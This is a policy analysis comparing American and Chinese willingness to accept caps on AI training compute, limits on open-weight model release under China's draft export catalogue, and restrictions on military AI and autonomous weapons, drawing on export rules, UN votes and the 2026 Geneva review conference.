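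China also has reasons to hesitate over a common ceiling. If the ceiling applied only to new training runs, American companies could keep using models they had already trained above it, while Chinese companies could never train one that large. China also could not easily reach the ceiling while the chip controls remained. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. China would probably ask for access to chips as part of any agreement.

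But the same forecast makes a ceiling more attractive to China than no agreement. If the gap is going to widen, a rule that stops American training runs from growing would benefit China considerably, even if Chinese companies take years to reach the limit. Chinese leaders may not believe the forecast, though, and a government that expects to catch up soon has less reason to want a ceiling.

The United States is probably more reluctant to accept a common ceiling on computing power, while China is probably more reluctant to accept an equal percentage cut or a freeze. The judgement about the United States is better supported, because Trump has said openly that he does not want to slow down and wants to keep the lead. The judgement about China rests mainly on what it would lose and on its officials' repeated complaints about American attempts to hold the country back.

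A promise to match the other state's limits leaves open what form the cap should take. If the United States promises to limit its training runs "as far as China does", China could take this to mean the same maximum size, and the United States could take it to mean the same percentage reduction. Each could sincerely offer to match the other and still propose a rule the other would reject. The two states would have to agree on a unit before either promise had any effect, and their interests conflict over the unit as much as over the size of the cut.

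### Is verification the real obstacle?

Another view is that the United States and China could not make a credible agreement to cap computing power even if both wanted one, because neither could check that the other was keeping it. "Pacing the Frontier" states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development. On this view, it is unsurprising that neither government has offered a cap, and the lack of an offer is weak evidence of what either would accept once the tools existed.

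A cap on training would be hard to verify. An inspector would need to know how many chips a developer has, how long they ran and what they were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The developer could also divide the work among several sites, or use fewer chips for longer. A cap on data centres would be easier to check, since large sites need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide, but a developer could still train a very large model by taking more time.

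Even the number of chips in China is uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the computing power in China. A developer who gathered a tenth of that smuggled computing power in one place could carry out 10^26 operations in about six weeks. An American president who accepted a cap without a way to find such a cluster would be taking a real risk. Chinese leaders would have a similar problem with American companies, which could hide a forbidden run among far more chips.

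Verification is therefore a serious enough obstacle that either government could reasonably refuse to sign a cap today, but it doesn't explain what the two governments have said. Trump said that the danger was a hoax and that the United States had to win. He did not say that he would accept a cap if inspectors could check it. Beijing objected to containment, and Guo did not mention inspection. The signatories had asked for help developing the missing verification tools, which a government could give without limiting its own companies. If verification were Washington's only objection, it could easily have granted this request.

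## Which state is more reluctant to limit open-weight release?

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Most of China's leading developers publish the weights of their best models.

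If customers use a model to break into computers, a company that sells access to it can block them, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University writes that withdrawing an open model after release would have "no practical effect", because copies would remain online. Users can also retrain a downloaded model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than building the model did.

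A limit on open release has to apply before publication, because a government can't recover models that have already been published. A late cap on computing power, by contrast, can still stop the next training run. Delaying a harmless model by three months deprives the public of three months' use, which is a lesser mistake than releasing a dangerous one. That is a reason to wait when tests give a worrying or unclear result, but it does not justify blocking every model, since researchers and small companies rely on open models for useful work.

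One state's limit also does little if the other publishes something equally capable. Roughly,

best model anyone can download = the better of (best American open model, best Chinese open model).

Suppose we could score a dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and the United States allowed open release of models scoring up to 40 while China allowed up to 70. Once developers had reached both limits, the public would have a model that scored 70, and lowering the American limit to 20 would not change that. Webster wrote in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. An American limit on its own would therefore do little at present, while a Chinese limit would do much more, at least until developers elsewhere filled the gap.

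### Washington moved from monitoring to encouragement

Biden's Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report assessed marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, a model that explains how to make a poison adds little marginal risk if the same instructions are easy to find online.

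The officials found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. They recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some weights. They accepted that a limit might become necessary but didn't commit anyone to imposing it, so their position is rated a weak 1 on the five-step scale.

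Biden's short-lived AI Diffusion rule restricted the export of weights for the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. A company that might have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign data centre could therefore publish them worldwide without it.

The Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. It also argued that open models have strategic value because they could become the standard that businesses and researchers around the world build on, and it called for that standard to be American. The government's arrangements for pre-release review also exempt open-weight models. The current American score is 0.

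The strategic argument for open release depends partly on China. Washington would rather foreign companies build on American open models than on Chinese ones. A limit that bound China equally would remove some of that motive, so the United States might accept tighter limits than its plan suggests if China accepted them too.

In 2026 the American debate was mostly about Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill in January 2025 to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. The later dispute centres on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model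 came from distillation. Senior American officials have threatened investigations and possibly sanctions, and China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of "stigmatizing Chinese companies".

Sanctions could make Chinese open models harder to obtain in the United States. Amazon Web Services offers models from Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But even a complete ban on Chinese models would restrict American users and Chinese suppliers without limiting open release by American companies, so it would not count as restraint here.

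The same is true of a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, and some operators must obtain permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. The rule may therefore slow the supply of new open models more than anything Washington has asked of its own developers, but it limits Chinese developers.

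Nobody has really tested whether the American government would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model. Webster notes that the leading American developers do not release their best models openly, so officials have had no reason to intervene. He sees the export controls involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a hint that officials might do so.

### Beijing encouraged open models and named their risks

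China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 also supports open source. It calls for cross-border open-source communities and fewer barriers to sharing basic resources. It also calls for safety guidelines for those communities, a caution that the American plan did not match.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is more explicit about the dangers. It warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass into systems built on it, and version 2.0, released in September 2025, adds that open release can make it easier for criminals to produce malicious models. Neither document limits what a Chinese company may publish. China scores a 1 because the two documents accept that open release needs some safeguards.

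The Chinese government's conduct is better evidence. Webster argues that Beijing already had the regulatory power to limit open releases, so its failure to use that power suggests that officials were not worried enough to act. DeepSeek published its V4 model in April 2026. Alibaba had recently kept its best model closed for the first time, but the open releases by DeepSeek, Moonshot and others suggested that this was Alibaba's own commercial decision.

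There were signs of a change in July. Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Two of its sources said any restrictions might apply only to future models. Webster suggested watching that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai for a signal. Xi Jinping's call there for "secure and controllable" AI could be read as support for limiting the release of open weights, which cannot be recalled afterwards, but it could equally mean something else.

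### What the October 2026 draft would require

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 additions that concern AI, six are bans and 17 are restrictions, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

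A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, performance at a specialised task, use, safety or training efficiency.

Core technology means the weights, source code, architecture designs and methods for training or running the model more efficiently. ChinaTalk notes that the draft does not name a ranking body, and existing ones often disagree.

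The first condition would currently catch nothing, since no known Chinese training run has been that large. The parameter condition matters more, because of how Chinese companies design their models. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where active parameters are those the model uses at any one time and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which its name indicates that 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an assumption made only for illustration, the run would have taken about 2.3×10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 175 trillion tokens. The model is therefore above the second threshold and probably well below the first.

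ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could also stay just below the threshold. But they might still need a licence for a popular or efficient model that reached the top ten.

The licence sounds like a serious obstacle to open release, but the ministry would grant it automatically. Suppose the draft becomes law unchanged and a developer wants to publish a new model with 2.4 trillion parameters:

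1. The developer checks whether the model falls under a ban. One proposed ban covers AI that can generate malicious code and evade defences, if it meets set benchmarks and could attack critical systems. The automatic licence does not apply to banned technology.
2. If no ban applies, the model's size still makes it a restricted technology.
3. The developer tells the ministry that it intends to publish the weights and receives an automatic licence. The spokesperson said that companies could essentially export as soon as they had reported, according to Xinhua.
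4. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer cover them.

Other ways of supplying the same model abroad would face different requirements.

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Requirement under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's API, app or online service | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| On cloud servers that the Chinese company owns abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
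| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On someone else's servers abroad, without publication | Ordinary licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

China does not yet have a procedure for granting automatic licences for technology exports, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It does use automatic licences for imports of goods, and companies usually wait ten working days for them. A similar wait for model weights would be a small inconvenience, but the ministry could make the process slower. Colville says its delays in issuing ordinary licences for rare earths in 2025 disrupted supplies worldwide.

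The scheme's registration requirement has been in force since October 16. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies before making them, including exports already under way on that date. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registration is separate from licensing and does not mean the proposed bans and restrictions already apply. The actions that require registration include authorising foreigners to use technology held in China, and the firm gives a licence to use model weights as an example. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source release.

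Registration does not seem to have stopped companies from publishing. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release within a week, according to an account linked to state television and quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The account had an interest in reassuring foreign users, but MiniMax separately confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Two successful registrations show that companies can get through the process, but not how the ministry would treat a model that worried it.

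The interim arrangement also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, because the new controls won't cover models that are already public. Nobody can recall published weights, so a rush of releases during the consultation would permanently reduce what the final rule could achieve.

### Is there a final text?

The ministries do not appear to have published a final version of the catalogue by early December 2026. Comments closed on November 15. Two days later, the state-run Global Times confirmed in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) that the consultation had ended, but still described the additions as proposals. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also described the catalogue as a draft that day.

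Earlier revisions suggest how long the ministries may take. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the ministries proposed controls on battery and gallium technology on January 2, 2025. The official notice of the final text is dated July 15, a little over six months later. The revision before that took about a year, from late 2022 to December 21, 2023. At a similar pace, the AI controls would become final between about April and October 2027.

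They may also become weaker. The lawyers Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that the ministries narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technology in the 2022 draft after hearing from industry. The final 2023 catalogue had 134 entries, down from 164 in the previous version. Work on the present draft began in the first half of 2026, and lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng said that it already reflects several of the companies' concerns, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News in *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*.

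### Safety limit or bargaining power?

The ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that controls would help keep AI "under human control". The proposed ban on exporting technology that generates such code fits this explanation well, since it targets a dangerous ability and offers no automatic licence. So does the exemption for API access, because a developer that runs the model itself can watch for abuse and cut off the users responsible.

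The rules for large models are harder to explain this way. A model could need a licence because it has many users or because its developer trained it efficiently, and neither makes it dangerous. The controls also cover only transfers abroad, although a Chinese criminal could misuse the weights as easily as a foreign one.

The treatment of open release is the clearest problem. A company would need an ordinary licence to install its model privately on one foreign customer's servers, but would automatically receive a licence to publish the weights to everyone. The reverse would make more sense if the purpose were to keep dangerous models from people who might misuse them. Biden's export rule had the same weakness, which suggests that export law is poorly suited to limiting publication, whatever a government's motives are.

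The other reading is that Beijing wants to protect valuable technology and gain bargaining power. The draft puts AI on the same list as advanced solar panels and gene therapies, where Chinese companies are also competitive. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance". ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a way of listing technologies that other countries depend on, and notes that sales of Chinese AI companies to foreign owners would now need registration. Beijing had already forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots, and export law would give officials another way to block such deals.

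Xinhua reported that the ministry has also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. Favouring members would make more sense as a way to reward them with access to Chinese technology than as a safety measure.

Automatic licences are also an odd way to protect technology, because foreign rivals can study published weights as easily as anyone else. They make more sense if Beijing wants to keep the benefits of open release for now and have the option of stopping it later. Colville similarly thinks that the present priority is monitoring, but that the ministries have created leverage they could use to delay, block or steer future releases.

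Chinese officials may not separate safety from protecting technology this sharply. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. ChinaTalk judges that the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property and those on hacking mainly protect state security. That seems the most plausible account. The hacking ban looks like a genuine safety limit, while the licensing of general models seems mostly meant to protect technology and provide leverage.

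### Does the draft change the ranking?

China's conduct and interests suggest that it was the more reluctant state in 2025. Its government had let companies publish some of their best models, and those companies depended on openness much more than their American rivals did. Publishing had won them users and trust abroad, though it cost them some revenue. China's documents scored slightly higher than American ones that year, with 1 for naming the risks against 0, but a statement of principle is the easiest kind of evidence to produce, and both governments were encouraging open models.

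China would therefore lose more from a common limit. If the two governments agreed to ban companies from publishing the weights of any model as capable as the best closed ones of a year earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on selling access as they do now. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to withhold the weights of their leading models if those models reached that level, and would give up the main thing that distinguishes them from American competitors. Foreign customers would lose something too, because open weights give businesses more control over their data and costs than an API does (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

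A limit on open-weight release would mostly burden China, whereas a common ceiling on computing power would restrict the United States more. American support for a release limit would therefore not show much willingness to accept restraint. Washington might still refuse one, since it wants American open models to succeed and its plan lets developers decide whether to release their models openly.

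The October draft does not reverse this ranking. It would leave open release almost unrestricted for most models, and registration would only require companies to tell the ministry what they are doing. China's score for open release in general stays at 1.

The ban on AI for hacking could be an exception. If it becomes law and officials apply it to general-purpose models, China would earn a 3 for that category, because it would forbid its own companies to publish some models. Much depends on the benchmarks and how officials interpret them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly intended for sensitive uses. If so, a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking might escape the ban, even though it could do the same damage once published.

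China is probably the more reluctant state to accept a general limit on open-weight release, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence of American reluctance to accept a common ceiling on computing power. Trump has openly rejected slowing down, whereas neither government has had to respond to a proposal for an equal limit on open weights. If China's commerce ministry refused to license the release of a powerful model because it was dangerous, there would be good reason to reconsider this judgment.

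China's reluctance may also decline as its companies catch up. Releasing open weights helps a trailing company win users who would otherwise choose the leader, but a company with one of the best models can charge for access instead. Alibaba and ByteDance already keep their top products closed. If others do the same, China would lose less from a limit on open release, and Beijing would have less reason to resist it.

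## Which state is more reluctant to limit military AI?

To limit military AI, a government has to restrain its own armed forces, whereas a cap on computing power or a limit on open release would fall mainly on companies. It can write a policy for its forces, which it can later rewrite, join other states in a political declaration, which has no legal force, or accept a treaty that binds it under international law. The United States and China have each led on one of these and trailed on another.

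Most of the diplomacy concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The operator of such a weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit or when. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if a person chooses each target.

Military AI also includes software that proposes targets to people, and armies already use it on a large scale. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian, describes tens of thousands of Israeli and American strikes in Gaza and Iran that relied on AI targeting systems. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect that software as long as a person approved each strike.

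### What the United States requires of its own forces

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and American officials have long argued that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and how the armed forces use it.

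A proposed weapon passes through the directive roughly as follows:

1. If a person still selects the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous and needs no special approval. A missile that steers itself towards a target its crew has chosen is an example.
2. Some autonomous weapons are exempt too, mainly those that work under human supervision and defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming attacks.
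3. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces deploy it.
4. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review, although the weapon still needs a legal review.

The directive binds the armed forces, so the United States scores a 3 on the five-step scale. It is a weak 3, because the directive regulates how the department approves weapons but does not forbid any.

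In February 2023 the Biden administration tried to spread similar practices abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree to steps that include conducting legal reviews, testing systems, training the people who use them, and building in ways to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the administration dropped that sentence when it revised the text in November 2023.

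The United States wrote the declaration and had to change little to endorse it, because American forces already had policies on most of these points and didn't have to give up any weapon. A state without such policies would have had to change more, at least if it took its endorsement seriously.

The United States has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons under both President Biden and President Trump. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the United States, India, Israel and Russia among the powers that had repeatedly blocked treaty talks. That list dates from December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so this opposition did not begin with his second term.

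### What changed at the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration kept citing the directive as proof of American responsibility. In November 2025 its delegate told the UN that the American military had been the first in the world to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. But it also weakened the institutions that make such a policy work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's independent weapons-testing office by about half, which left fewer people to check that weapons get the thorough testing the directive requires.

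Hegseth went further in his AI strategy of January 2026. He told the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfect systems. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy did not itself repeal Directive 3000.09, but the directive is departmental policy, so its reviews have less protection than a law would give them.

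The strategy also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. This soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded in February 2026 by declaring the company a risk to the department's supply chain. The dispute shows that the department would not accept a supplier's limits on top of its own, even one that covered only weapons without human control, though it does not prove that the department wanted to build such weapons.

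### What China would ban

China has offered to support a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons, which the United States has not. The offer's value depends on which weapons it covers. China set out its definition in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 2018 paper listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. Its 2022 paper used nearly the same list to define an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, one that states should prohibit:

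- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

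China's case for a ban concerns weapons with all five characteristics. Few weapons come close, as some familiar types show:

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that homes in on radar signals and cannot be recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that uses AI to find soldiers and can be recalled | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
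| Ship's automatic gun with a human supervisor | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The mine comes closest to meeting all five tests, though it contains no AI. The third weapon, the drone, is the kind that worries campaigners most, but it meets only two of them. Even if a developer let the drone keep learning in the field, the ban would still not cover it, because its operator could call it back.

Whether a ban joins its criteria with "and" or "or" matters even more than the individual criteria. A lethal weapon that works without human control may or may not have each of the other three characteristics, which gives eight possible combinations. A ban that requires all three characteristics covers one of these combinations, while a ban that requires any one of them covers seven. The combinations are not equally common in practice, but a government that wanted a broad ban could get much closer to one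 by using "or".

Armies also have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that meets every criterion in China's proposal. A weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target may attack the soldiers who launched it, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. China would therefore give up very little under the proposal and would remain free to deploy drones that find and attack people without supervision.

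The 2022 paper also sets a more demanding standard for "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which must always remain under human control, be weapons that people can suspend at any time, and be able to comply with the laws of war. China would accept a serious limit if it allowed only these weapons. But many weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable as the paper defines the terms, and it doesn't settle what should happen to them. For example, a weapon that people can stop but that attacks indiscriminately isn't acceptable, yet it falls outside the ban.

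China has not published any equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for its own forces. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025 repeats Chinese diplomats' broad principles, such as keeping weapons under human control and not using AI to seek absolute military advantage. The People's Liberation Army may have stricter rules that it keeps secret, but a rival can't match rules it has not seen. China scores 1 for endorsing the principle, and this score is less certain than the American one because China has published so little.

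### How each state voted and signed

The UN General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice, first in its First Committee, where all member states sit, and then in plenary. The resolutions are not binding. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025, resolutions on AI in the military domain in 2024 and 2025, and one on AI in nuclear command in 2025.

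The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the UN does not run, were first held in The Hague in 2023, then in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each ended with a non-binding text that governments could endorse.

| Text | Result (for–against–abstaining) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (First Committee) | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
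| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain, 2024 | 159–2–5 | For | Did not oppose |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Did not oppose |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | – | Endorsed | Endorsed |
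| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | – | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | – | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The results for 2024 and 2025 are from the plenary. Some entries are vague because UN summaries list the states that voted against a text or abstained, but not those that voted for it or were absent. China therefore either voted for the 2025 text on military AI or was absent. In 2024, Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the only three votes against the resolution on autonomous weapons.

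Even so, American votes have clearly shifted against UN resolutions on military AI. United Nations records from 2023 do not list the United States among the states that opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained. Two years later it voted against the third, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also switched from yes to no on the military AI resolution within a year.

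The military AI resolution called for little that was new beyond a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 where states would exchange views. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $78,000. The Dutch delegate, who introduced the text with South Korea, said it did not presume any fixed endpoint. The American delegate answered that the administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". She feared the resolution was a first step towards a global regime with power over American soldiers, and called attempts to settle AI's future at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

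The same statement welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN, so the US objection was partly to the forum. That is a fair reason to discount the vote as evidence about restraint itself. But hostility to the UN can't explain why the United States also declined to endorse the REAIM text in February 2026, because the UN had no authority over that summit.

Before the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, Britain spoke for 15 governments allied with the United States, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. They insisted that any negotiations take place under the weapons convention and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome", according to UN Transcripts. They shared some of Washington's doubts about a treaty, yet only Poland and Türkiye abstained in the plenary and none voted against. A government could therefore resist a treaty without opposing the resolution.

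China's record is more cautious than supportive. It abstained on resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, and it stopped endorsing the REAIM texts after the first summit. An abstention is hard to interpret, since a government may dislike a single paragraph or want to avoid offending either side. The 2025 resolution called on parties to the weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". When states voted on that paragraph alone, 138 supported it, 5 opposed it and 14 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The paragraph had 26 fewer supporters than the whole resolution, so the prospect of negotiations made some states hesitate.

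The nuclear resolution is weaker evidence than it looks. Its operative text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States voted against it, although Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024. But the demand covers these whole systems, not only the decision to fire. Britain and France also voted against it, though both had publicly committed to human control of that decision. The American vote therefore doesn't show that the United States wants machines to make that decision.

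China was not among the nine opponents. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that nuclear-armed states voted against the text or abstained in committee, which suggests that China abstained. The two governments were probably closer on this issue than they appear in the table.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The clearest recent test was the weapons convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. The conference had to decide what to do with the elements of a possible instrument that an expert group had agreed on by consensus in September. The group had not decided whether the instrument would be legally binding.

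Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

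This outcome fits Underdal's law well, because the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties and Russia was the least willing of them. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that diplomats had told The Guardian that Russia deliberately stalled the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine also reported that China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

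Russia's resistance makes China's openness to a treaty less informative about its willingness to accept limits. If Beijing expected Moscow to block a treaty anyway, it could please the majority without having to accept limits. The United States had the same opportunity, but its delegates declined to commit to a binding treaty, and an adviser at Human Rights Watch criticised an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. The American refusal is firmer evidence than China's openness.

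The United States objected to the draft's substance as well as its legal form. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft at the September session and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have limited how armies use AI whether or not the final text was binding. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads the coalition Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. She has an interest in a strong treaty, but her account fits the reported amendments.

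Other governments were hard to classify too. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement to a treaty, so American reluctance was not unusual among countries with advanced weapons industries.

The majority may be able to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that under the convention, 65 parties, a majority, can call a negotiating conference open to all states. In principle there is enough support, since 163 states backed an October 2026 First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, though the total alone doesn't show how the United States or China voted. A treaty made this way would avoid Russia's veto but bind only the states that joined.

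### Two accusations

Critics of China say that the ban it supports was drafted to prohibit almost nothing, and judging by the text of its papers, they are right. The proposed ban covers a kind of weapon that hardly any army would want, and any weapon with an off switch would fall outside it.

In China's defence, banning a weapon early can be worthwhile, because a government gives it up more easily before its army depends on it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a precedent China cites, took effect before armies had widely deployed such lasers. The 2022 paper also describes its list of characteristics as not exhaustive, so Chinese negotiators could add to the definition or loosen it. But the list has stayed almost the same since 2018, even though autonomous drones have become much more capable. In 2018 China also said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development,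 which would let it keep working on them.

China's openness to a protocol in Geneva could mean that it is now willing to limit weapons outside its own definition. The debate there concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, a far larger group than weapons with all five characteristics in China's definition. If Beijing accepted a binding ban on even part of that larger group, such as weapons that target people, this accusation would no longer be fair. So far it has only said it is willing to negotiate.

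The United States faces the same accusation, that it supports norms that leave it free to act, and this was largely true of the Biden administration. It based its declaration on practices that American forces already followed under Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve any weapon they consider lawful and reliable. Even so, a review before deployment might stop a weapon that confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles, while a ban like China's would not stop that weapon if its operator could switch it off. If both countries adopted the directive, it would probably restrain more real weapons than China's proposed treaty would.

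The accusation is less convincing now, because Washington no longer supports many of these norms. It voted against a resolution whose sponsors used the phrase "responsible use", which also appeared in the American declaration, and it declined to endorse the 2026 summit text after endorsing the previous two. A critic of the present administration would instead have to say that it wants to be free to act and sees less need for norms.

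### Did the more reluctant party change?

The answer depends on which form of restraint one looks at:

| Form of restraint | More reluctant in late 2024 | More reluctant in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for its own forces | China | China, by a smaller margin |
| Political declarations and UN resolutions | China | United States |
| A binding treaty | United States | United States |

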